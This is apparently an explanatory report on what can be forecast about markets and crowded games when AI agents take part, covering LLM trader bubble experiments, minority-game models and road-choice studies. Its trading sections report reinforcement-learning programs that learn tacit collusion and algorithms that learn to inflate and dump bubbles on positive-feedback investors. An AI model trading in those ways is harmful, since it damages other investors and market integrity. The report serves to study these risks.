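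This makes it possible to forecast how active investors will do on average relative to the market without knowing whether the market will rise or which of them will do well. The shortfall depends on their costs. According to the Investment Company Institute, the American fund industry's trade body, investors in actively managed share funds paid average annual fees of 0.64 percent in 2024, while those in index funds paid 0.05 percent. If the market returns 7 percent a year, an extra annual cost of 0.6 percentage points leaves an investor with about 15 percent less money after 30 years.

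According to S&P Dow Jones Indices, 51 percent of active funds that invest in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2022, 60 percent in 2023 and 65 percent in 2024. Over the 15 years to the end of 2024, about 90 percent did. These counts test Sharpe's argument only indirectly, because they give small and large funds equal weight and leave out other active investors, such as hedge funds and private individuals. Most funds could beat the market in some year at the expense of those other investors. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French came closer to a direct test in 2010 by combining actively managed American stock funds into one portfolio, weighted by size. Between 1984 and 2006, this portfolio performed much like the market before costs but trailed it by about 1 percent a year after costs.

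The argument also relies on passive investors never needing to trade. Lasse Pedersen pointed out in 2018 that they do, because companies issue and buy back shares, and indices add and drop members. Active investors as a group can beat passive investors before costs by buying new shares and selling them to index funds at a higher price. Whether they still do so after costs depends on how much they gain from these trades, which Sharpe's arithmetic does not measure.

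## Do markets of AI traders keep the statistical patterns of human markets?

The arithmetic of active management holds no matter who trades, but volatility clustering and heavy tails may not, because researchers measured them in markets where people, or programs with rules that people wrote, made the decisions. Several groups have built artificial markets of LLM agents, programs that repeatedly query a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to decide what to do. Some of these markets produce these patterns and others don't, depending on which models run the traders, how they are mixed, and how strongly orders move prices under the market's rules.

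### Fifteen models in one laboratory market

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 experiment on price bubbles with 15 language models in place of people. Six traders forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period, and cash earns 5 percent. The traders' forecasts set the price:

pₜ = (average forecast of pₜ₊₁ + 3) / 1.05

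If everyone forecasts the fundamental value of 60 (3 / 0.05), the price is 60 and the forecasts come true. Other forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. If all six traders expect 100, the price today is 98.1, and if they expect 200, it is 193.3. The price is always a little closer to 60 than the average forecast is, so a bubble keeps growing only if the traders keep raising their forecasts.

The traders know the dividend and the interest rate, so they could work out that the asset is worth 60. They do not see the pricing equation or each other's forecasts. An exact forecast earns 1,300 points, and one that is off by 7 or more earns nothing. The experiment caps forecasts at 1,000, but traders learn this only if they try to go higher. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The table shows results for the original human groups and for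 nine of the models, each in a market where all six traders used that model.

| Traders | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 |
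| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 |

The other six models never formed a bubble. Only GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash behaved roughly as standard economic theory assumes, with forecasts at or very near 60. The remaining seven bubble-free models made systematic errors, and at least 79 percent of their agents failed a statistical test for unbiased forecasts.

Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results, but its bubbles took about 7 periods to grow and another 9 to lose half their height, compared with about 16 and 3 for human bubbles.

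Saxena and colleagues think bubbles need traders of middling ability, who can extrapolate an accelerating trend but do not calculate the fundamental value. In one test that supports this, Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

The 2008 study may also have been in some models' training data. When asked directly, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could identify the experiment from its instructions, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes used the pricing equation without being given it. This could explain some of the calm markets, but recognizing the experiment doesn't always prevent a bubble, because o3 also recognized it and its markets formed a bubble every time.

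### The same six traders, calm or bubble

With one model per market, repeated runs nearly always ended the same way, and Qwen3-32B was the only exception. Saxena and colleagues then put six models in one market. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, had always formed bubbles on their own, while R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini never had. They ran this market 50 times, changing only the random seed.

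Bubbles formed in 52 percent of the runs. In 30 percent, prices stayed calm and usually close to 60, and in the other 18 percent they moved around without forming a bubble. With only 50 runs, the true frequency of bubbles is probably between 38 and 66 percent. A forecaster could therefore state the odds but not predict the outcome of the next run. The first half of a run didn't reliably show the outcome either, because 12 percent of runs were fairly calm for 25 periods and then formed a bubble.

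The bubbles were possible because the cautious models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, changed their behaviour. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen much above 650, but it went well beyond that. Saxena and colleagues placed one or the other among five Qwen3-14B traders. Each began by forecasting 60, earned little, and then switched to following the trend.

| Sixth trader | Its average points per period | Periods for the bubble to grow | Periods to lose half its height |
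|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with the fundamental value, which slowed the bubble. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the other traders' forecasts, which earned it more and made the bubble sharper. In a market like this, a trader does well by forecasting what the others will forecast, so a more capable trader doesn't necessarily pull the price back towards its fundamental value.

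Only one mixture produced such varied outcomes, and the markets with five Qwen3-14B traders formed a bubble every time. Mixing models can make the outcome unpredictable, but nobody has yet shown which mixtures do this.

### Steadier than people in one task, less efficient in another

An earlier experiment found LLM traders much steadier than people. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had traders buy and sell an asset over 30 periods and then redeem it for 14 units of cash. The dividend and interest rate also implied a value of 14, so the fundamental value never changed. The researchers ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 identical agents per market, and compared them with 19 human markets.

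The typical gap between price and value, measured as root mean squared error, was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 1.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.4 for Mistral Large, 4.2 for Grok-2 and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. For the average human price it was 20.7, far more than the asset was worth. Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced small bubbles that burst, and GPT-3.5 prices rose steadily without a crash.

These results conflict less with *Machine Spirits* than they appear to. The guaranteed payment of 14 at the end gives every trader a reason to sell when the price is far above 14, and the forecasting experiment has no such payment. Henning and colleagues also found that mixed markets were less consistent. In three markets with four agents from each of the six models, prices stayed near 14 in two and formed a bubble in the third.

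Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that LLM traders reproduced several patterns from classic human experiments, such as heavier trading when traders disagreed more. Changing the prompts to strengthen or weaken particular habits of reasoning significantly changed the size of the bubbles, so a measured bubble size reflects the prompt as well as the model.

In a different kind of market, LLM traders did worse than people. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Each of eleven buyers has a private maximum price, and each of eleven sellers has a private minimum. They post offers, and a trade happens when a buyer's and a seller's offers meet. Supply equals demand at 2.00 dollars, with six trades per round, but no trader knows this. Smith's subjects still got close to that price within a few rounds. In the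 table, the spread is the standard deviation of prices around 2.00 dollars, as a percentage of that price. The LLM figures are averages of ten runs.

| Traders | Spread, round 1 | Spread, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains achieved, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8 | 3.5 | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 67% |
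| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini showed the steady narrowing seen in the human data. GPT-5.4 traders often improved their offers by one cent at a time and ran out of time before agreeing, and so many worthwhile trades never happened.

The two experiments require different skills. Henning and colleagues' traders could calculate the right price from their instructions, which language models do well. In Smith's market, the right price depends on what 22 traders privately know, and they reach it only if they are willing to compromise. Good performance in the first market is therefore weak evidence that LLM traders will find the right price in the second, which is closer to how a stock exchange works.

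### Do heavy tails and volatility clustering appear?

Fifty periods are too few to measure a tail exponent or the slow fading of volatility, so researchers have looked for these patterns in larger simulations. *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 GPT-4o agents the profiles of typical Chinese retail investors, based on real users of an investment website. The agents read news, posted on a simulated forum and traded ten stock indices over five simulated months in 2023. Yang and colleagues reported heavy-tailed returns, a link between volume and returns, and volatility clustering. In the GARCH model they fitted, volatility faded slowly, as it does in real markets.

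This evidence is encouraging but thin. Five months contain only about a hundred trading days, too few for a reliable GARCH estimate. The agents also read real news from the same months, so some of the clustering could have come from the news instead of the trading. When Yang and colleagues replaced some of the news with alarming rumours, the ratio of sell orders to buy orders doubled and prices fell sharply, which shows that news affected the agents.

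*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second simulation, which included a comparison without any LLM traders. The market had 1,000 traders, most of which followed a fixed formula that combined the fundamental value, the recent trend and random noise. For up to five traders, the model Llama 3.1 8B chose whether to buy or sell, while a formula still set the order price. The table compares one-minute returns from the simulation with those of 18 Japanese shares. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are.

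| Market | Kurtosis | Autocorrelation of absolute returns after 1 minute | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shares | 7.85 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Simulation, no LLM traders | 5.11 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Simulation, five LLM traders | 5.87 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Heavy tails and some clustering appeared with or without the LLM traders, so this simulation gives no evidence that LLM traders create these patterns. It shows only that a handful of LLM traders placing unusually large orders did not destroy the patterns. Hashimoto and colleagues counted clustering as present whenever the autocorrelation was positive. All the simulations failed the stricter test of how slowly clustering fades, because nearly all of it was gone after five minutes, whereas in real shares more than half remained after ten.

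The LLM traders did seem to add one pattern, a tendency for returns to be lower after the price had come close to its all-time high. At new highs they sold far more often than they bought, which is consistent with this pattern. But the size of the effect varied so much across the five runs that its average was, by a rough calculation, only about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, separated the traders from the market more directly. He asked DeepSeek and GPT-4o for trading decisions in situations that varied in the recent price trend, what other traders were doing and the trader's own profit or loss, then fitted a simple formula to the answers. The fitted traders followed trends, copied others and sold shares that had made them a profit, much as human investors do. Yet when he put them in a simple market, returns were close to normally distributed,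 with excess kurtosis of about 0 (a normal distribution has exactly 0). He then kept the same traders but raised the price-impact coupling, the amount by which a given imbalance of orders moves the price, and excess kurtosis rose above 7.

A short calculation shows why the coupling matters so much. Suppose that a 1 percent rise leads trend followers to buy, and their buying raises the price by a further g percent, which leads to more buying, and so on. The total rise is:

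1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

The feedback strength g is the traders' response to a price move multiplied by the price impact of their orders. If g is 0.5, the original move doubles. If g is 0.9, it grows tenfold, and if g is 1 or more, it continues until traders run out of money or change their minds. Questioning a language model can reveal its response, but the price impact depends on how many offers are waiting in the market and on the rules for matching them.

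Itkin showed that we can't tell from LLM traders' decisions alone whether their market will keep the statistical patterns of human markets. He chose the coupling rather than measuring it, so he did not show what a real market of LLM traders would do. His traders also had much less information than the ones in *TwinMarket*, which could explain some of the difference between the two results.

The evidence is also weak that AI traders switch strategies in the way that calms the market in Lux and Marchesi's model. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used prompts to make some agents sensitive to gaps between price and fundamental value. This did not reliably make agents switch to trading on that value in any of the four language models they tested. Each comparison involved only 32 agents, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

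### Traders that learn to hold back

Trading programs can also learn without a language model, through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and repeating the profitable ones. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several such programs were given an asset's value and other investors were not. The programs earned more than they should have under competition, although they never communicated and had no instructions to cooperate.

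A simplified example shows what they had to gain. Two traders know that a share priced at 100 is worth 103, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 1 unit, the price reaches 102 and each earns 1. If both hold back and buy 0.75 units each, the price reaches 101.5 and each earns 1.125. This restraint is hard to sustain, because a trader who secretly buys 1.125 units while the other holds back earns about 1.27. It also makes the price less informative, since the price stays further from 103.

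The programs used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every trade, the program updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (profit + discounted value of the best next action)

The weight w sets how quickly the program discounts old results. Dou and colleagues found two ways such programs came to trade less aggressively.

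When there was little random trading by others and prices responded weakly to information, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near the level expected if they all did so. If it moved far from that level, which suggested that somebody was trading too much, they all traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profits. This threat made cheating unprofitable. Dou and colleagues proved that fully rational traders could sustain the same arrangement under these conditions, but not when random trading was heavy or prices responded strongly to information.

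In those noisier markets the programs still earned extra profits, because of an error in how they learned. Aggressive trading has more variable results, so it eventually produces a run of heavy losses by chance. The program then lowers its estimate of what aggressive trading earns and stops doing it, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. Good luck has no lasting effect, because the program keeps using a strategy that seems to work and its estimate gradually returns to the truth. All the programs therefore end up trading too cautiously, and they share a larger profit as a result. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

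Less random trading increases joint profits under the first mechanism but reduces them under the second. Putting more weight on future profits strengthens the first mechanism and has little effect on the second. An observer who knew the conditions could therefore predict how the group's profits would change, even without being able to predict any program's next order.

Both mechanisms are debatable cases of collusion. Antitrust law has traditionally looked for an agreement or communication, and these programs had neither. The term fits the price-trigger strategy reasonably well, since each program's restraint depends on the threat of punishment, but it fits the second mechanism badly, because no program responds to what the others do and each is wrong about its own best strategy. Researchers also often treat prices above the competitive level, or sellers who undercut each other in tiny steps,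 as signs of collusion, but Struski and colleagues point out that LLM traders can produce the same signs merely by being bad at reaching the competitive price.

The simulations also gave every program the same algorithm with the same settings. A better algorithm could break the timid arrangement by trading more aggressively. Dou and colleagues reply that no firm would want to introduce one, because the others would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. This is not very convincing, since the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up, and cartels usually break because of that kind of temptation.

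### Programs that plan a bubble

The programs in that study reacted to the last period's price and asset value. In a follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the informed traders can also anticipate how their actions will change the market later. The market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise, and arbitrageurs, who want to bet against a bubble but have limited means. The informed traders can buy heavily at the same time, wait for the positive-feedback investors to push the price higher, and then sell to them together.

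Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presented the work as showing how AI traders could manipulate those investors. In slides for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) reported that the algorithms learned to do this in simulations, causing higher volatility and sudden reversals resembling crashes. If real traders behaved this way, volatility clustering and heavy tails would probably survive, but a model fitted to earlier data could badly underestimate how often crashes happen.

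### What central bankers worry about, and how many such traders exist

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. The economist Markus Brunnermeier described a different danger at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium in August 2026. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. Prices would then be harder to interpret, and central banks would be at a disadvantage when they tried to influence markets. He recommends simpler central-bank rules and separate markets that people could fall back on.

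His argument is mostly about understanding individual agents, and *Machine Spirits* only partly supports it. Markets with a single model were easy to predict after a few trial runs, even without knowing how the model reasoned, but the mixed market was not easy to predict even though researchers could read every agent's stated reasons.

Researchers have much more evidence about what AI traders do in simulations than about how much real trading they do. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 studies published up to September 2026 and found 80 that tested a system that made its own trades in simulations, on historical data or in live markets. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit trading costs, so the reported profits are a poor guide to whether firms would want to use such systems.

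AI traders have begun to see some use in real markets. Dou and colleagues note that American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and that major hedge funds are adopting AI. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade in real markets. They also cite a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56 percent of British adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. Most of them presumably still made the final decision themselves. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three-quarters of firms used AI, but only 2 percent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

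## What can be predicted when agents compete for a limited resource?

In real markets, competition is mixed with news, wealth and trading rules, so its own effect is hard to see. It is easier to see in simple games. In the games below, each player does best by choosing what the others don't expect, or by going where the others don't go.

### Penalty kicks

In football, a penalty reaches the goal in about a third of a second, so the goalkeeper must choose a side before seeing where the ball is going. A kicker who always shot to the same side would be easy to stop. Game theory predicts that both players will use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so each player's probabilities must make the opponent's two options equally good.

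Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tested this prediction on 1,417 penalty kicks in professional soccer in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). The table shows how often kickers scored. A kicker's natural side is the side they can kick harder to, which is the left for a right-footed player.

| | Keeper dives to natural side | Keeper dives to other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
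| Kicker shoots to other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

If the keeper dives to the kicker's natural side with probability q, both shots succeed equally often when

69.9q + 92.9(1 − q) = 95.0q + 58.3(1 − q)

which gives a q of 58 percent. A similar calculation for the keeper says that kickers should choose their natural side 61 percent of the time. The actual figures were 57.7 percent for keepers and 60.0 percent for kickers. Someone who knew only the four scoring rates could have predicted both frequencies to within two percentage points, but their best guess about the next kick would have been right only 60 percent of the time.

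The test is weaker for individual players. A kicker who takes 40 penalties and has an 80 percent chance of scoring on either side can easily show a gap of about 13 percentage points between the two by chance, so the test would detect only a large mistake. Players also take penalties weeks apart, which makes it easier to avoid a pattern. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders found that top tennis players won about equally often when serving to either side, as the theory predicts, but switched sides too often for their serves to be random.

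In the essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that someone who watches a chess champion play a weaker opponent can't predict the champion's moves, but can confidently predict that the champion will win. The forecast depends on the difference in skill, so knowing that both players are excellent doesn't help predict which one will win. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player whose rating is 400 points higher is expected to score 91 percent of the available points in their games, while two equally rated players would each score 50 percent.

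### A bar that is sometimes too crowded

With many players, competition often takes the form of crowding. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many came in past weeks. If everyone believes the same forecast, it will be wrong. For example, if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes.

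Suppose each person goes with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Average attendance is 60, and the standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9

so between about 50 and 70 people come in most weeks. Whether the bar will be too crowded is still close to a coin flip, since 60 or more people come in 54 percent of weeks. A probability near 0.6 is also roughly what a mixed-strategy equilibrium requires. If people went much less often, the bar would nearly always be pleasant, and those at home would have a reason to go.

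Each of Arthur's simulated people has several rules for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the past month", and acts on the one that has been most accurate. Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022) quotes Arthur's explanation of why this keeps attendance near 60. If 70 percent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people for a while, only about 30 people come. People then switch to rules that forecast about 30, so more of them start going. According to Arthur's working paper *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (1994), individual beliefs never settle, but the population as a whole converges to a stable pattern. Zambrano (2004) later showed analytically that attendance comes to resemble the game's mixed-strategy equilibria, which explains why it looks random even though nobody in the simulation chooses at random.

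Average attendance alone is a poor guide to how much attendance varies. If all 100 people went in three weeks out of five and stayed home in the other two, average attendance would still be 60, but the standard deviation would be 49.

### The minority game

In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified El Farol into the minority game, which lets researchers study these fluctuations systematically. In every round, each of N agents, where N is odd, chooses left or right, and the side with fewer agents wins. Everyone sees which side won each of the last M rounds. There are 2^M possible histories, so if M is 2, the four histories are left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right.

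A strategy is a table that names a side for each history. Each agent gets two random strategies at the start, keeps track of how often each would have won, and follows the one with the better record. The game's behaviour depends mainly on the control parameter:

α = 2^M / N

Challet and Marsili, in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, found that the game has a phase transition at an α of about 0.34. With 101 agents, increasing the memory from five rounds to six crosses this transition, raising α from 0.32 to 0.63.

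| | α below about 0.34 | α above about 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner after a given history | Each side wins half the time | One side wins more often |
| When the same history returns | The other side tends to win | The same side tends to win |
| Gap between the two sides | Much larger than with coin flips when α is small | Smaller than with coin flips, and close to it when α is very large |
| Individual agents | All switch between strategies | Some always use the same strategy |

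The gap is the difference between the numbers of agents on the two sides. If each of N agents chose a side by flipping a coin, the variance of the gap would be N, so with 101 agents the typical gap would be about 10.

Below the threshold, there are too few distinct strategies for the number of agents, so many agents follow the same one. Moro's *The Minority Game* calls these agents a crowd. If the crowd chooses left after a particular history, left loses, and strategies that prescribed it lose points. When the same history recurs, the crowd tends to choose right. Over many rounds, each side wins half the time after every history, so the last M winning sides don't help predict the next one.

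As in a competitive market, the agents' behavior removes simple forecasts of the gap's direction, but its size remains predictable. Simulations with different numbers of agents and different memories have about the same variance per agent if they have the same α. When α is small, doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the typical gap, whereas it would grow by only 41 percent if the agents chose by coin flip.

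According to *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008), the size of fluctuations below the threshold also depends on the strategies' initial scores and on how strictly agents follow the better strategy. Fluctuations are smaller if agents start with a strong preference for one of their strategies, or if they sometimes use the worse one. Above the threshold, neither detail affects the long-run size of fluctuations, so α is enough to predict it.

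Also, the winner is unpredictable only to agents that remember as many rounds as the rest. In *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, Challet, Marsili and Zhang put one agent that remembered four rounds among agents that remembered three. When α was small enough, this agent profited while the average agent lost, because it could exploit the crowd's tendency to reverse itself. Even longer memories did not increase the advantage. Above the threshold, the extra memory made the agent do worse than the others.

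Random behaviour can help a crowded population by reducing the variance per agent. If that variance is 5, adding half as many agents who flip coins should reduce it to (5 + 0.5) / 1.5, or about 3.7. Challet and colleagues found a larger reduction in simulations.

The basic game makes everyone play every round, but real speculators would stop if they kept losing. In *Minority Games and stylized facts*, Challet, Marsili and Zhang let agents sit out unless one of their strategies had beaten a benchmark. They also added producers, who trade for business reasons and always follow one strategy. With enough speculators, this version produced volatility clustering and heavy tails. Both disappeared when enough speculators took into account how their own choices affected the result.

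### Seven small language models

Several researchers have replaced these simple agents with language models. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used seven agents running small, older models, chosen to resemble software that could run on a device without an internet connection. In each round, every agent either requests a shared resource, such as a charging slot, or holds back. The agents that requested it win if the number of requests is within the capacity, C; otherwise the system is overloaded and those that held back win.

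The agents know neither the capacity nor the size of the group. Each agent has a model that predicts the next total from recent ones, and a separate program turns the prediction into a probability of requesting the resource. Some agents follow their model's prediction and others tend to do the opposite. In the more sophisticated versions, these tendencies change with experience, and similar agents can form groups.

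Johnson compared these agents with agents that flipped a biased coin, requesting the resource with probability C/7, where C is the capacity and ranged from 1 to 6. When capacity was below about half the population, the coin-flipping agents caused the fewest overloads. At higher capacities, the most sophisticated agents did best and caused almost no overloads. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps or harms.

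Much of this crossover may arise simply because the coins' average number of requests matches the capacity, while the sophisticated agents' average stayed around three or four even when capacity was higher. The table compares Johnson's coins with seven fair coins, whose odds don't change with capacity.

| Capacity | Overloads, coins matched to capacity | Overloads, fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
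| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Fair coins become the better choice once capacity exceeds half the population, although they have no intelligence. At a capacity of 1, Johnson's most sophisticated agents overloaded the system in 91.5 percent of rounds, close to the fair coins' 94 percent. Overload rates are low at high capacity, but with a capacity of 6 and an average of 3.5 requests, almost half of the resource goes unused.

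Johnson also reports that when the system was failing, at a capacity of 1, agents that followed their model's predictions won 84 percent of rounds. An agent can win an overloaded round only by not using the resource, so most of these wins must have come from holding back.

### What blocs do to the total

In the version with groups, the agents usually sorted themselves into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. Johnson's program supplied the mechanism for forming groups, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would form them unprompted. It does let us calculate how grouping affects the total.

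Suppose the members of a bloc always act together, and each bloc requests the resource in half of the rounds, independently of the others. A bloc of size s then adds s²/4 to the variance of total requests. Seven separate agents give 7 × 1/4 = 1.75, blocs of three, three and one give (9 + 9 + 1)/4 = 4.75, and one bloc of seven gives 49/4 = 12.25. The average number of requests per round is 3.5 in every case. In the last row of the table, the two blocs of three always do the opposite of each other.

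| Grouping | Variance of total requests | Overloads at capacity 2 | Overloads at capacity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven independent agents | 1.75 | 77% | 6% |
| Independent blocs of 3, 3 and 1 | 4.75 | 75% | 25% |
| One bloc of 7 | 12.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Opposed blocs of 3 and 3, plus 1 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% |

Two groups with the same bloc sizes can produce very different totals, depending on whether the blocs act independently or in opposition. When the blocs act in opposition, the total is always three or four, so it is almost perfectly predictable.

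When capacity was scarce, forming groups reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points in one of Johnson's comparisons. Johnson attributes such reductions to the groups' small size, which limits the variance, but the table gives little support to this explanation. If average demand is already above capacity, less variance means more overloads, because total demand falls within capacity less often. The groups probably also changed how often agents made requests.

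### Do larger models coordinate better?

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested commercial models and told them both the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and a capacity of 2, a group of larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, caused overloads in 72.5 percent of rounds, compared with 53.8 percent for smaller models from the same companies. Agents choosing by fair coin flip would have caused overloads in 31.25 percent.

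Mori and Johnson think that more capable models reason more alike and so act together more often. They caution that the comparison between model sizes was not fully controlled, because the runs also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added. With three agents and a capacity of 1, overloads ranged from 25 percent when all the agents were "risk-averse" to 89 percent when all were "optimists". A 19-point difference between model sizes could therefore partly reflect the prompts.

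Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, let 20 GPT-4o agents walk around a grid containing a bar that became uncomfortable with 12 or more inside. The agents could talk to others nearby, and the prompt didn't tell them to visit the bar or to avoid crowds. In all ten runs, average attendance settled slightly above 12. Some agents invited others to the bar, and one repeatedly left to make room. Attendance was repeatable, but treating the agents as independent would not have explained why.

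### Two roads and one warning

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) offers the clearest comparison with people. Each day, every commuter chooses one of two identical roads. If n of N commuters take a road, the journey takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so everyone travels for 60 minutes if they split equally and 100 if they all choose the same road.

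Ezaki and colleagues ran groups of 50 agents, all using GPT-5.4 mini, for 60 rounds under four conditions. The agents chose between two roads and always knew their own recent journey times. In the first condition, they received no other information. In the second, they also received a report of both roads' times. In the third, they instead received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. In the fourth, the tip came with a warning that many drivers might follow it and congest that road. Imbalance is the average distance of a road's share of agents from 50 percent.

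| Daily message | Imbalance (points) | Average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 96 |
| Both roads' times | 23 | 71 |
| Tip | 13 | 64 |
| Tip and warning | 47 | 95 |

Choosing roads by coin flip would have averaged 60.8 minutes, and the agents did worse than that in every condition. Without a message, nearly all of them switched roads every day, which moved the congestion from one to the other. With the tip and warning, nearly all stayed on the same crowded road, apparently because they expected others to switch. When 47 agents shared one road, any one of them could have cut the journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but few did. This continued in all ten groups when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

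Individual choices were easy to predict in these two conditions. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, a predictable pattern can't last because someone would gain by exploiting it. The patterns in these choices lasted because every agent used the same model and almost none of them exploited the patterns.

Giving agents different information shortened journeys. In groups of 20, journeys averaged 71 minutes when everyone received the two roads' times and 95 when everyone received the tip and warning. When five received the warning and the rest received the times, the average fell to 65. The agents who saw the times favoured the emptier road, the warned agents avoided it, and the two tendencies partly cancelled out.

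The results also varied between models. The warning added only about 3 minutes to journeys for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither got stuck on one road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut its journeys with the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck at its default reasoning level, even with the tip alone, and didn't get stuck with reasoning switched off. So a forecaster couldn't assume that a newer model, or more reasoning, would improve the result.

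Twelve groups of 20 people did much better than the AI groups. They averaged about 62 minutes, both with the reported times and with the tip and warning, almost exactly what they would have averaged if everyone had chosen by coin flip. Some people usually followed the message and others usually avoided it, and these habits were fairly stable from the first half of the game to the second. The groups stayed balanced because the followers and avoiders roughly offset each other. The comparison with the AI groups is not exact, since people received a bonus for shorter journeys and played at a different time.

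Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents in groups of 20 and gave every player the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| AI agents in the group | People taking the tipped road | Average journey, people | Average journey, AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 |

The people increasingly used the road that the agents avoided, although they were poor at judging how many agents there were. On average, they guessed that AI made up 63 percent of the group when there were 5 agents and 69 percent when there were 15. They could learn which road was faster from their own journeys, without knowing who was on each road.

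With 15 agents, the result was close to a simple forecast in which all the agents take one road and all five people take the other. For that split, the formula gives 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people.

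## Can a population of AI agents be forecast from tests of single agents?

In the road experiment, Ezaki and colleagues ran groups of agents to learn what they would do together. It takes fewer resources to test one agent thoroughly and calculate from the results what many would do together.

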